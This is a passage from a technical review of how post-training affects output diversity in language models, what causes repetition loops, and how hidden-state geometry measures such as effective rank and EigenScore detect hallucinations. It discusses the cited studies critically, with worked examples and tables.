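The model had the same weights under both prompts, so its effective rank on a fixed set of web texts would also be the same. Such a measurement therefore cannot show how varied the model's answers to a particular prompt will be.

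Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples. Adding a single metaphor to the training data raised an image's share to between 48 and 92 per cent of outputs when it was the image the model already used most often for that topic. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, did not have this effect. However, the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when the training data contained five to seven copies of it, so the paper's conclusion that supervised fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong.

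*The Alignment Tax* (2026) concludes the opposite, that post-training causes the loss. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers to each. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. The grouping relied on shared word pairs, so it could count two paraphrases as different answers. The two conclusions could both be true, because a base model may have a strong preference that appears only when the text looks like an assistant's reply, and post-training makes every reply look like that.

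### Fine-tuning on more varied data

If narrow data reduce diversity, varied data should be able to increase it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models with the people whose answers they were learning to imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

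$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2,$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. If people choose equally among four options, $C$ is 0.25. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, $C$ is 0.52. The ratio of the model's value to the human value is then about 2.1, so the model offers about half as many effective choices.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on answers to three large surveys of public opinion and values. Beforehand, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough human answers, all four had ratios close to 1 on all three surveys. The researchers repeated the experiment with human-written programs, measuring how similar the programs' structures were instead of requiring exact matches. The models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where a ratio below 1 means more variety than people. Fine-tuning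 moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

Skobelev and colleagues call the starting models "base models", but all four had already been instruction-tuned. Their results therefore show that a model can be mode-collapsed before a given round of fine-tuning, but they don't show that pre-training alone causes the collapse. The metaphor experiments are better evidence for that claim.

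A theorem explains why more data should help. If $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The term under the root is how much the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss on human answers. If $C(p)$ is 0.25 and this excess is 0.01, the model's collision probability must lie between 0.15 and 0.35. Researchers can measure a model's loss on human answers but seldom know the lowest possible loss, so they cannot calculate the bound from a loss curve alone.

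The theorem guarantees only that a well-trained model matches its training distribution. If that distribution comes from two teacher models, a well-trained model will adopt their narrow range, which is consistent with the large loss of diversity in the Think line. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that an imperfectly fitted model can be either more or less varied than its target. For example, if 90 per cent of people choose one of two options and an undertrained model gives each a probability of one half, the collision probability is 0.82 for people and 0.5 for the model, so the model is too varied. A diversity score can therefore be judged too low only by comparison with a target.

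### Uncertain tokens and settled answers

Output entropy can miss a loss of diversity in reasoning models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per mathematics problem before and after RLVR and computed two kinds of entropy. Token entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token. Answer entropy describes how widely the 32 final answers are spread. In two models, they moved in opposite directions:

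| Model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5 → 65.4 |
| DAPO, 32 billion parameters | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0 → 61.3 |

A model can be unsure whether to write "so" or "therefore", or whether to factor an equation or use a formula, and still reach the same answer every time. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) supports this explanation. It tracked Qwen3-14B through RLVR and found that entropy increased most for tokens that were uncertain at the start. The most uncertain fifth of tokens also stayed largely the same, with an overlap above 86 per cent.

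Token entropy does not always rise. In the AceReason and Skywork models, both kinds of entropy fell. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B, which started from the same model, but its answers were slightly more varied. An alarm based on token entropy could therefore miss convergence in one model and overstate it in another.

Some of the fall in answer entropy comes from better accuracy, since a model that always gives the one right answer has an answer entropy of zero. But *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that answer entropy also fell on questions the base model almost never solved, where the trained model often settled on wrong answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that the model gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not yet solved during training. The paper attributes this to the loss of diversity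 on solved questions carrying over to unsolved ones.

### Geometry and diversity at the same stages

The table sets the changes in Tülu 3.1's effective rank beside the changes in Olmo 3's semantic diversity.

| Stage | Effective rank, Tülu 3.1 | Diversity, Olmo 3 Think | Diversity, Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rises | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | Rises | −4 | −23 |
| RLVR | Falls | +4 | −5 |

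In the Think line, diversity moved in the opposite direction to Tülu's rank at every stage. In the Instruct line, the two moved in the same direction only during RLVR, when both fell. Applying RL directly to the base model preserved 93 per cent of the model's diversity, so reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a large loss.

This is a reason to doubt that effective rank tracks diversity, but it doesn't refute the idea. The models and training data differ, and Li and colleagues measured rank on web texts, whereas Karouzos and colleagues measured answers to prompts. SFT results also vary between studies, since Liu and colleagues found that SFT lowered effective rank.

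Fortier and colleagues avoid one of these differences by sampling answers from the Tülu 3 family itself. DPO made those answers slightly more alike, although Li and colleagues found that it raised effective rank. The disagreement about DPO therefore does not come only from differences between Tülu and Olmo. Fortier and colleagues' results can't provide the same check for SFT, because they did not give the 100 prompts to the base models.

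Other evidence better matches the geometry in Tülu, where rank rose under SFT and fell under RLVR. Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, a form of RLVR, using the same starting model and mathematics problems. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original model solved 63.2 per cent of the questions at least once in 256 attempts. SFT raised this to 66.9 per cent and DAPO lowered it to 55.2 per cent. Across six benchmarks, SFT never reduced the number of questions solved, while DAPO reduced it on four.

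But a model can solve more questions without giving more varied answers. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with two methods, reinforcement learning and SFT on the model's own shortest correct solutions. The two methods moved token entropy, answer entropy and the number of unique answers in opposite directions. Among correct solutions, word variety was 15 per cent lower after reinforcement learning. Pass@k did not show this difference, and Li and colleagues' pass@256 result for Tülu has the same limitation.

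No study appears to have measured both the effective rank of hidden states and the variety of sampled answers in the same model after each stage of post-training. Liu and colleagues came close, but they report no results from the analysis of sampled answers they describe.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) measured how strongly signals passed along the connections between a model's components. In three model families, the pattern of signal strengths varied more between inputs after online reinforcement learning than before. This doesn't contradict the fall in effective rank in Tülu, because effective rank is a different measure, but it shows that "internal diversity" can rise or fall depending on the definition.

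Effective rank can also miss a loss of diversity because it does not change when all hidden states are scaled by the same factor. Suppose a hidden state gives two tokens scores of 1 and 0, so their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If training makes every final hidden state five times longer, the scores become 5 and 0 and the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007. The model now almost always picks the first token, but effective rank and all cosine similarities stay the same. Layer normalization can prevent hidden states from growing, but larger unembedding weights would have the same effect on the probabilities. Token entropy would detect this change.

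Hidden states can still help increase diversity. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) used them to calculate a bonus for responses that differed from one another, both when selecting answers and during reinforcement learning. The bonus increased diversity and eliminated the usual loss in pass@k at large $k$. This shows that hidden states can distinguish useful alternatives among answers to the same prompt, but not that their effective rank across unrelated texts would be a warning sign that those alternatives are disappearing.

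Output entropy has had some success as a warning sign, but not in every model. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints with different amounts of SFT. "Rank" in the title means the checkpoints' order by performance, not matrix rank. In one model, checkpoints with lower entropy before reinforcement learning tended to reach a lower peak pass@10 (rank correlation 0.69). Single-attempt accuracy beforehand predicted the peak slightly better (−0.75), so the checkpoints that looked best at first tended to end up worst. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, however, the checkpoints finished in the same order as they started.

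## Repetition and loops during text generation

A language model can also repeat itself within a single response, sometimes until it reaches the length limit. In 2022, *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* attributed this to anisotropy. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors for tokens in the same sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95, and the paper argued that such similar vectors lead a model to produce the same tokens at different steps. That explanation would make anisotropy a warning sign of looping, but the paper's own results support a narrower claim, that anisotropy prevents one particular remedy for looping from working.

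### Contrastive search

Looping depends heavily on decoding, the rule that picks each next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for a continuation with a high total probability. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95.

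The paper proposed another rule, contrastive search, which penalizes tokens that resemble earlier ones:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{v \in V^{(k)}} \Big\{ (1-\alpha)\,p(v \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \max_{j<t} \cos(h_v, h_{x_j}) \Big\}.$$

Here $V^{(k)}$ holds the $k$ most probable tokens, $h_v$ is the hidden state that candidate $v$ would have if the model added it to the text, and $h_{x_j}$ is the hidden state of an earlier token. The paper used $k=8$ and $\alpha=0.6$ for GPT-2.

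Suppose the text so far is "The film was too long and too", and the two leading candidates for the next word are "long" and "loud". The table shows their scores in a model with well-spread hidden states and in one with crowded hidden states.

| Model | Candidate | Probability | Highest similarity to an earlier token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well spread | long | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.37 |
| Well spread | loud | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
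| Crowded | long | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.39 |
| Crowded | loud | 0.20 | 0.96 | −0.50 |

The well-spread model picks "loud". In the crowded model, the penalties are nearly equal, so the model picks the most probable word and repeats "long", as it would under greedy decoding. A component shared by all vectors therefore weakens contrastive search, just as it weakens a search engine that ranks documents by raw cosine similarity.

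To spread the vectors apart, the paper fine-tuned GPT-2 small with an extra loss that penalised each pair of tokens in a text if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeded 0.5. It compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with "unlikelihood" training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. The diversity score is the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences in the output. Human-written text scores 0.95.

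| Fine-tuning | Greedy | Beam search | Nucleus sampling | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| With the extra loss | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The results are evidence against the idea that crowded vectors cause loops. Adding a training loss that spreads the vectors apart raised the score for avoiding repetition under greedy decoding only from 0.04 to 0.05. Unlikelihood training helped greedy decoding far more, although it left the vectors more alike than the extra loss did. The ordinary model also had crowded vectors, yet it hardly repeated itself under nucleus sampling. The extra loss made a large difference only to contrastive search, the one decoding rule that uses the cosine similarities between vectors.

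Repetition can also cause similar vectors. In one example, the model trained with the extra loss kept the vectors of a human-written opening well apart, but beam search still produced a loop. The same words in nearly the same context tend to get similar hidden states, so measurements of looping text will show homogenization whatever caused the loop.

### Most of the models were not strongly anisotropic

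Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, then measured isotropy in 38 language models, which covered 16 languages and ranged from 117 million to 30 billion parameters. Their isotropy score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors of tokens in the same text. GPT-2 small scored 0.10 and GPT-2 medium 0.25. The other 36 models scored at least 0.53, including GPT-2 large at 0.70.

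GPT-2 large nevertheless produced loops. Su and Collier gave it the openings of web documents and had it generate up to 200 tokens. Its diversity score was 5.38 per cent under greedy decoding and 4.04 per cent under beam search, compared with 92.54 per cent under contrastive search and 93.61 per cent under nucleus sampling. Looping therefore does not require extreme crowding. An isotropy score of 0.70 still means an average cosine of 0.30, well above that of random vectors, so the result does not rule out a role for milder anisotropy.

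Together, the two papers undermine most of the original causal claim. Contrastive search did need well-spread vectors, since its penalties barely differed between candidates in GPT-2 small and medium. GPT-2 large, however, needed no extra training for it. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, its diversity under contrastive search was 92.2 per cent with the extra loss and 92.5 per cent without. The isotropy score has a more basic problem as a warning sign because it is measured on ordinary text and doesn't depend on the decoding method. GPT-2 large has the same score under greedy decoding, where it loops, as under nucleus sampling, where it seldom does.

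### Correlation dimension

A measurement taken during generation might work better. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) treat generation as a path through a space of states, with one state per token. The path keeps reaching new parts of the space in healthy text, but returns to the same few in a loop. They use "mode collapse" to mean loops and other repetitive writing within one response.

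Their measure, correlation dimension, starts from the fraction of pairs of states that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other:

$$C_t(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{t(t-1)} \sum_{i<j\le t} \mathbf{1}\big(\|x_i - x_j\| < \varepsilon\big).$$

If this fraction grows like $\varepsilon^d$, the correlation dimension is $d$. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of close pairs, so $d$ is 1. On a flat surface the number quadruples, so $d$ is 2. To estimate $d$, Du and Tanaka-Ishii fit a straight line to $\log C_t(\varepsilon)$ against $\log\varepsilon$, using radii between 500 and 1,200 for Qwen3-4B-Base, their main test model.

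They can update the fraction after each new token without recounting every pair. If $N_t$ is the number of close pairs among the first $t$ states, and $m$ of those states lie within $\varepsilon$ of the new one, then

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + m, \qquad C_{t+1}(\varepsilon) = \frac{2N_{t+1}}{t(t+1)}.$$

For example, 100 states form 4,950 pairs. If 99 pairs are close, the fraction of close pairs is 0.02. If the next state is close to 20 of the earlier ones, 119 of 5,050 pairs are close and the fraction rises to about 0.024. The work per token grows only linearly with the length of the text.

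A few returns to nearly the same state can greatly reduce the correlation dimension. A dimension of 8 means that the number of close pairs grows about 1,100-fold between the two radii, 500 and 1,200. Suppose that after 1,000 ordinary tokens, 0.001 per cent of pairs lie within 500 and 1.1 per cent within 1,200. The model then writes the same 25-token sentence eight times, passing through identical states each time. This adds 700 identical pairs, about 0.1 per cent of the total, to the count at each radius. If nothing else changes, the dimension drops from 8 to about 2.9. A simple search for repeated strings would have found this loop by the end of the second copy, so correlation dimension is most useful if it also detects repetition whose wording varies.

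### What the trajectory consists of

Du and Tanaka-Ishii refer to the model's "internal trajectory", but they measure vectors of next-token log-probabilities, not hidden states. Because the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, they sum the values within each of 10,000 groups.

The model computes the log-probabilities from the final hidden state, so if the final hidden states repeat, the log-probabilities do too. But measuring the log-probabilities gives no direct information about the middle layers, and a low correlation dimension doesn't imply a low effective rank. A loop through 25 very different states could have a correlation dimension close to zero and an effective rank near 25.

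*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) examines text-to-speech systems that lose count of repeated words when reading text aloud. It tracks the effective rank of the decoder's hidden states as the text gets longer. Across six models, the rank grew on repeated text at a median of 0.46 times its rate on other text of the same length, and it kept growing in five of the six. This slower growth may not be a sign of failure, because even a system that read the repetitive text perfectly might need fewer distinct states.

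### Entropy and distinct word pairs

Du and Tanaka-Ishii compared correlation dimension with two simpler signals in one run of Qwen3-4B-Base. Output entropy fluctuated well before the text began to loop, and the share of distinct two-token sequences dropped only once the repetition was obvious. Correlation dimension stayed stable during normal writing and then fell sharply. It did better in this run, but one run is not enough to tell how often it would raise a false alarm. They also chose the range of radii partly because an earlier range had reacted too strongly to small changes in the text.

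They then varied the temperature, a number that divides the token scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens. As the temperature fell, loops became more common and the average correlation dimension decreased.

The better evidence that correlation dimension adds information comes from runs that held output entropy constant by continually adjusting the temperature. Loops still formed when the target entropy was low, so looping does not require a fall in entropy. At a target of 2 nats, exact loops were less common, but correlation dimension still declined as the text became repetitive in subtler ways. In one example, the model reuses a sentence template about the philosopher Martin Heidegger and changes one term at a time.

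Entropy could not give a warning in these runs because the experimenters held it constant. If the model's own predictions become sharper, the temperature has to rise to keep the entropy constant. That temperature, or the entropy before the adjustment, might give the same warning with much less computation.

### Damping the value cache

To test whether the collapse could be prevented, Du and Tanaka-Ishii changed the model's memory of the text. A transformer stores the value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache. They looked for directions along which these vectors change slowly from one token to the next, by solving

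$$\Sigma_\Delta u = \lambda\,\Sigma u,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the value vectors and $\Sigma_\Delta$ the covariance between each vector and the next. The number $\lambda$ is roughly the correlation between successive tokens along direction $u$. Near 1, the component barely changes, and near 0, one token's component does not help predict the next.

Their method, Reinforced Mode Regulation, weakens directions with $\lambda$ above 0.8. Each application removes about 70 per cent of the component along such a direction from the newest token's value vector and about 26 per cent from one 200 tokens back. The reasoning behind the method comes from a toy model in which a point jumps left or right and is more likely to jump towards the side where it has spent more time. At low temperatures the point gets stuck on one side, but weakening its memory of past positions very slightly frees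 it.

In the main test, Qwen3-4B-Base continued an article on Heidegger for 1,000 tokens. Damping the slowly changing directions in the cache raised the share of continuations that did not collapse from 8 to 56 per cent at a temperature of 0.7, and from 5 to 33 per cent with entropy held at 1 nat. Damping randomly chosen directions with the same strength worked less well, which is evidence that the slowly changing directions matter and that the benefit does not come from disturbing the cache in general.

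These percentages are partly circular, because a continuation counts as "non-collapsed" if its correlation dimension stays above 8. They show that the intervention keeps the dimension high, which doesn't necessarily prevent repetition. Ratings by other language models provide a partial check, and they were about the same with and without damping for non-collapsed texts of 1,000 tokens generated at higher temperatures. However, for adding new information, one judge, GPT-5-mini, gave these texts only 2.5 out of 10 without damping and 2.2 with it. The judge's instructions reserve scores below 3 for major failures such as repetition loops. A correlation dimension above 8 therefore doesn't guarantee that a text keeps adding new information.

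The intervention also cannot establish that low dimension causes loops. It weakens what attention carries forward from recent tokens, so it might work by making copying harder, with the higher dimension as a by-product. A slowly changing direction is not a sign of trouble by itself, since the largest $\lambda$ was close to 1 in most layers of a healthy run too. In a collapsing run, the second-largest $\lambda$ fell towards zero, leaving a single dominant direction.

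### How copying reinforces itself

The most direct explanation for persistent loops is that each copy of a passage makes another copy more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured this effect, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement to 11 newer models and up to 200 repetitions. The odds of continuing the repeated passage rose steeply over the first few copies, then kept climbing slowly in most models.

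Small differences in these probabilities greatly affect whether a loop continues. If a model repeats each token of a 20-token sentence with probability 0.99, it completes another copy 82 per cent of the time and ten more copies 13 per cent of the time. At 0.999, the figures are 98 and 82 per cent.

Top-p sampling can then make the loop impossible to escape. With a threshold of 0.9, any token with a probability of at least 0.9 becomes the only candidate, so the model always picks it. If every token in the repeated passage reaches that level and stays there, the loop cannot end. Chen and Wang found that 71 to 100 per cent of their test passages, depending on the model, were locked in this way throughout the last ten repetitions measured. None were locked when the models sampled from all tokens.

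An alarm based on hidden states alone cannot show whether a model could escape a loop. Chen and Wang fed each model a fixed repeated text and calculated what different sampling rules would do with the same predictions, so the hidden states were identical whether or not the rule allowed escape. The difference between these cases is smaller in practice, because a tiny chance of escape may not be enough to end the loop. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 structured outputs, such as lists and tables, even when it could sample from all tokens, compared with 59 with its usual settings.

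In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the persistence of loops to attention. Once a model begins to loop, some attention heads concentrate on a short stretch of recent text. In models that encode position by relative distance, a token in one copy relates to the text before it almost exactly as the matching token did in the previous copy. The attention weights, and therefore the output, are then nearly the same in each repetition.

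Their remedy deletes the repeated stretch from the cache when it detects a loop. On prompts designed to cause loops, it cut the loop rate of Qwen3-1.7B under greedy decoding from 100 to 1.3 per cent. Pruning the cache continuously, without waiting for signs of a loop, left the rate at 79.8 per cent, so timing mattered. To detect loops, the method used the variety of recent words, how well the recent text compressed, and runs of very confident predictions, and it also checked that the repetition was persisting. None of these signals requires measuring the geometry of hidden states. They detect a loop only after it has begun, but that was early enough to rescue most responses.

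### Repetition in the training data

Models may also loop because they learned from repetitive text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) trained GPT-2 models on data sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that models trained on more repetitive data produced more repetitive text. According to Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the study also made the models ignore some repeated words during training, which reduced the repetition they generated. That intervention is stronger evidence about cause than any of the correlations with geometry.

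Training data cannot be the whole explanation, however. Vera Zúñiga tested 17 models by giving them random pairs of tokens. From each pair, the model produced its most probable next token, then repeated the step with only the latest two tokens as context. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever from 43 per cent of the starting pairs, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-Neo-125M, although both are transformers of similar size trained on the Pile. Several Pythia and GPT-Neo models most often arrived at the same token, a line break, but only the Pythia models kept repeating it.

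The test is far from normal writing. In a companion study, widening the context from two tokens to 16 removed this behaviour completely in four of six models. The comparison also doesn't control for the optimizer, the tokenizer or the order of the data. Still, it shows that models with the same training text and nearly the same size can differ greatly in how they respond to a token they have just produced.

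### Identical loops with different mechanisms

Even a single model can reach the same loop in different ways. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. The model fell into a repeating cycle in 82 per cent of cases. They then prompted the model with each repeated passage, written twice with nothing before it. The model produced exactly the same repeated text from both kinds of prompt.

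After the natural openings, the model's predictions had high probabilities and low entropy from the start. After the bare repeated passages, its predictions were uncertain at first and became confident as the copies accumulated. Two attention heads supported the repetition in both settings. Many others contributed a little after the natural openings, while a few counteracted it after the repeated passages. Sampling changed which words the model repeated after natural openings but usually left the copied passages intact.

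Part of the difference in confidence may come from selection, since Mahaut and Franzon kept only the natural openings that led to loops. Even so, the result makes it less plausible that one warning sign would work for all loops. In the copying setting, entropy would fall as the loop developed, but in the natural setting it was already low when the first copy began. A geometric measure could have the same problem if the two mechanisms affect hidden states differently, so researchers would need to test it on both.

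*Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar division in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Loops of repeated statements began after the model's attention shifted suddenly to tokens it was uncertain about. Loops of repeated numbers instead took hold as the repeated pattern filled the recent context.

### Loops in reasoning models

If homogenized representations can cause looping, the most plausible case is in reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems from an American mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate, looped in 4 per cent. In one case, the researchers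 gave the larger model the small one's text from just before a loop, and it continued without looping.

Their explanation is that the small model has not learned to tell certain situations apart. Suppose the training data contain five equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the data show the correct step 70 per cent of the time and a return to an earlier point 30 per cent of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the situations does best by dividing the 70 per cent equally among the five correct steps, which gives each a probability of 0.14, while going back still has a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore always goes back, even though the data favour moving forward.

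Pipis and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen whenever a model's representation collapses many distinct contexts. In that case, homogenization would come before the loop and help cause it. But, as with neural collapse, contraction is harmful only if it merges contexts that need different next steps. An average cosine similarity or effective rank over all tokens could easily miss such merging. A better test would check whether, at the points where loops begin, the small model's hidden states distinguish the available next steps as well as the larger model's do.

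Raising the temperature largely stopped the looping, because the model sometimes generated a step forward by chance. It did not make up for what the small model had failed to learn, and the model's responses remained much longer than those of QwQ-32B.

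## Wrong answers and failed reasoning

Unlike a loop, a fluent wrong answer isn't obvious in the text, so several detectors look for errors in the model's hidden states. The best-known ones sample several answers to the same question and measure how far apart their hidden states lie. For these detectors, the warning sign is a wide spread, which suggests an unreliable answer, while a narrow spread suggests that the model is confident. A model that knows who first flew in space will name Yuri Gagarin every time, while one that is guessing may name several people. A detector that flagged homogenized hidden states would therefore flag the model that knows the answer and miss the one that is guessing.

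### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed an early measure of this spread, called EigenScore. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token from the model's middle layer. Let $G$ be the matrix of dot products between these vectors, after subtracting from each vector the average of its own coordinates. For $K$ answers, the score is

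$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(G + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log\lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G+\alpha I$, and $\alpha = 0.001$ keeps the logarithm finite when answers coincide. Two identical vectors of length one give eigenvalues of 2.001 and 0.001 and a score of −3.1. Two perpendicular ones give a score of about 0. A higher score therefore means more disagreement.

In LLaMA-7B, EigenScore detected wrong answers to questions about short passages with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for word overlap between answers and 0.64 for perplexity. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore (0.84 compared with 0.83).

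### Effective rank across answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, replaced the determinant with effective rank. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Take the last token's hidden state from the middle layer for each answer.
3. Compute the effective rank of the ten vectors, normalizing the singular values directly.

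The result lies between 1 and 10, and they interpret it as the number of different meanings among the answers. They tested this measure on general knowledge (TriviaQA), questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ) and search-engine queries (Natural Questions). The table shows the average AUROC over the four datasets.

| Method | Main source of the signal | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
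|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Hidden states | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text of the answers | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.775 |
| Asking the model if its answer is false | The model's own judgement | 0.678 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Length-normalized entropy | Token probabilities | 0.616 | 0.657 | 0.637 |

Effective rank had the highest score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead was tiny. Discrete semantic entropy uses the text of the answers instead of the tested model's hidden states. A second language model groups the answers by meaning, and the method calculates the entropy of the group sizes. It scored within 0.01 of effective rank in all three models, so most of the useful information seems to be whether the answers agree, which can be determined from their text. Effective rank took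 9.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.7 for discrete semantic entropy, because it needs no second model.

Both hidden-state methods also depend on the sampling temperature. When Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1 for Mistral, the average AUROC of effective rank fell to 0.68, and asking the model about its own answer worked slightly better (0.70). At that temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

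### Agreement on a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues published the sampled answers to several questions. These six show what effective rank can and cannot detect:

| Question | Sampled answers | Main answer correct? | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's population that died in the Second World War | Always "3%" | Yes | 1.00 |
| Who the temple of Vesta was built for | "Vesta" or "the goddess vesta" | Yes | 1.71 |
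| What became an official language of Canada in 1969 | "french", "Quebec", "constitution" | Yes | 2.82 |
| Where the sphenoid bone is | "head", "brain", "skull" | No ("brain") | 2.86 |
| Symptoms of IFAP syndrome, a rare genetic disorder | Many different lists | No | 7.80 |
| Who Frick removed from the police force | Always "the corrupt" | No | 1.00 |

For the first question, all ten vectors are the same, so the matrix has only one non-zero singular value, which makes up the whole total. The entropy is therefore 0 and the effective rank is 1. For the IFAP syndrome question, the largest singular value makes up only 20 per cent of the total. The entropy is 2.05, so the effective rank is $e^{2.05}$, or about 7.8. The method correctly treats the first answer as reliable and the second as doubtful.

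No threshold can separate the wrong answer about Frick from the correct "3%", because the model repeated the wrong answer every time and so got the same best possible score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in what a model has learned often escape detection in this way. The two middle cases, one correct and one incorrect, are also hard to separate because their scores differ by only 0.04. Differences in wording can raise the rank even when the meaning is the same, as "Vesta" and "the goddess vesta" raise it to 1.71.

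Neither method subtracts the mean vector of the answers, so a shared component can hide disagreement. When asked who verbally attacked the sports commentator Steve Stone, Mistral gave five different answers, but the effective rank was only 2.51. It would have been close to 5 if the answers' vectors had been perpendicular. Llama's three answers about Canada scored higher than Mistral's five, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

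Chen and colleagues tried to catch consistent errors by clipping the top 0.2 per cent and bottom 0.2 per cent of activations, which they expected to make the model less overconfident. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by about 0.01, but that figure covers all answers, so it doesn't show how many consistent errors the clipping caught. *D-Score* (2026), which looks for errors in the hidden states of a single pass, defines hallucination as a claim the model treats as false or uncertain. This definition excludes wrong answers that the model confidently treats as true.

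Post-training could make this blind spot larger. Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers converge even on questions it almost never solves. A detector based on spread would then report more confidence without any gain in accuracy.

### Abrupt moves within one reasoning trace

Sampling ten long chains of reasoning takes a lot of computation, and comparing them doesn't show where any one went wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a version for single responses, which averaged the effective rank of hidden states over groups of three neighbouring layers. The value was about 1.9 for nearly every response, and its AUROC was 0.57, barely better than chance.

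Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for abrupt moves instead. Their method, GeoReason, averages the hidden states within each reasoning step to get one vector per step. It then projects these vectors onto 16 directions chosen to separate first errors from correct steps. If $z_t$ is the projected vector of step $t$, two of the main features are

$$\|z_t - z_{t-1}\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|z_t - 2z_{t-1} + z_{t-2}\|,$$

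the size of the latest move and how much it differs from the previous one. If four steps lie at 0, 1, 2 and 6 on a line, the last move is 4 and differs from the previous one by 3.

One version, the "teacher", is given the labels of the correct steps even during testing, so nobody could use it in practice. The other, the "student", is a recurrent network that learns to imitate the teacher from unprocessed hidden states. The table shows each version's AUROC for detecting incorrect steps.

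| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Linear probe | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| PRM800K | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| HaluEval | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Alvarez and Baheri interpret the teacher's success as evidence that errors leave a geometric signal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the teacher measures each step's distance from the average of the steps labelled correct, and each correct step pulls that average towards itself. If the hidden states were pure noise with variance 1 per dimension, and a trace had four correct steps, the expected squared distance from the average would be 0.75 per dimension for a correct step and 1.25 for an incorrect one. The teacher could therefore partly separate correct from incorrect steps even if the hidden states contained no information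 about errors.

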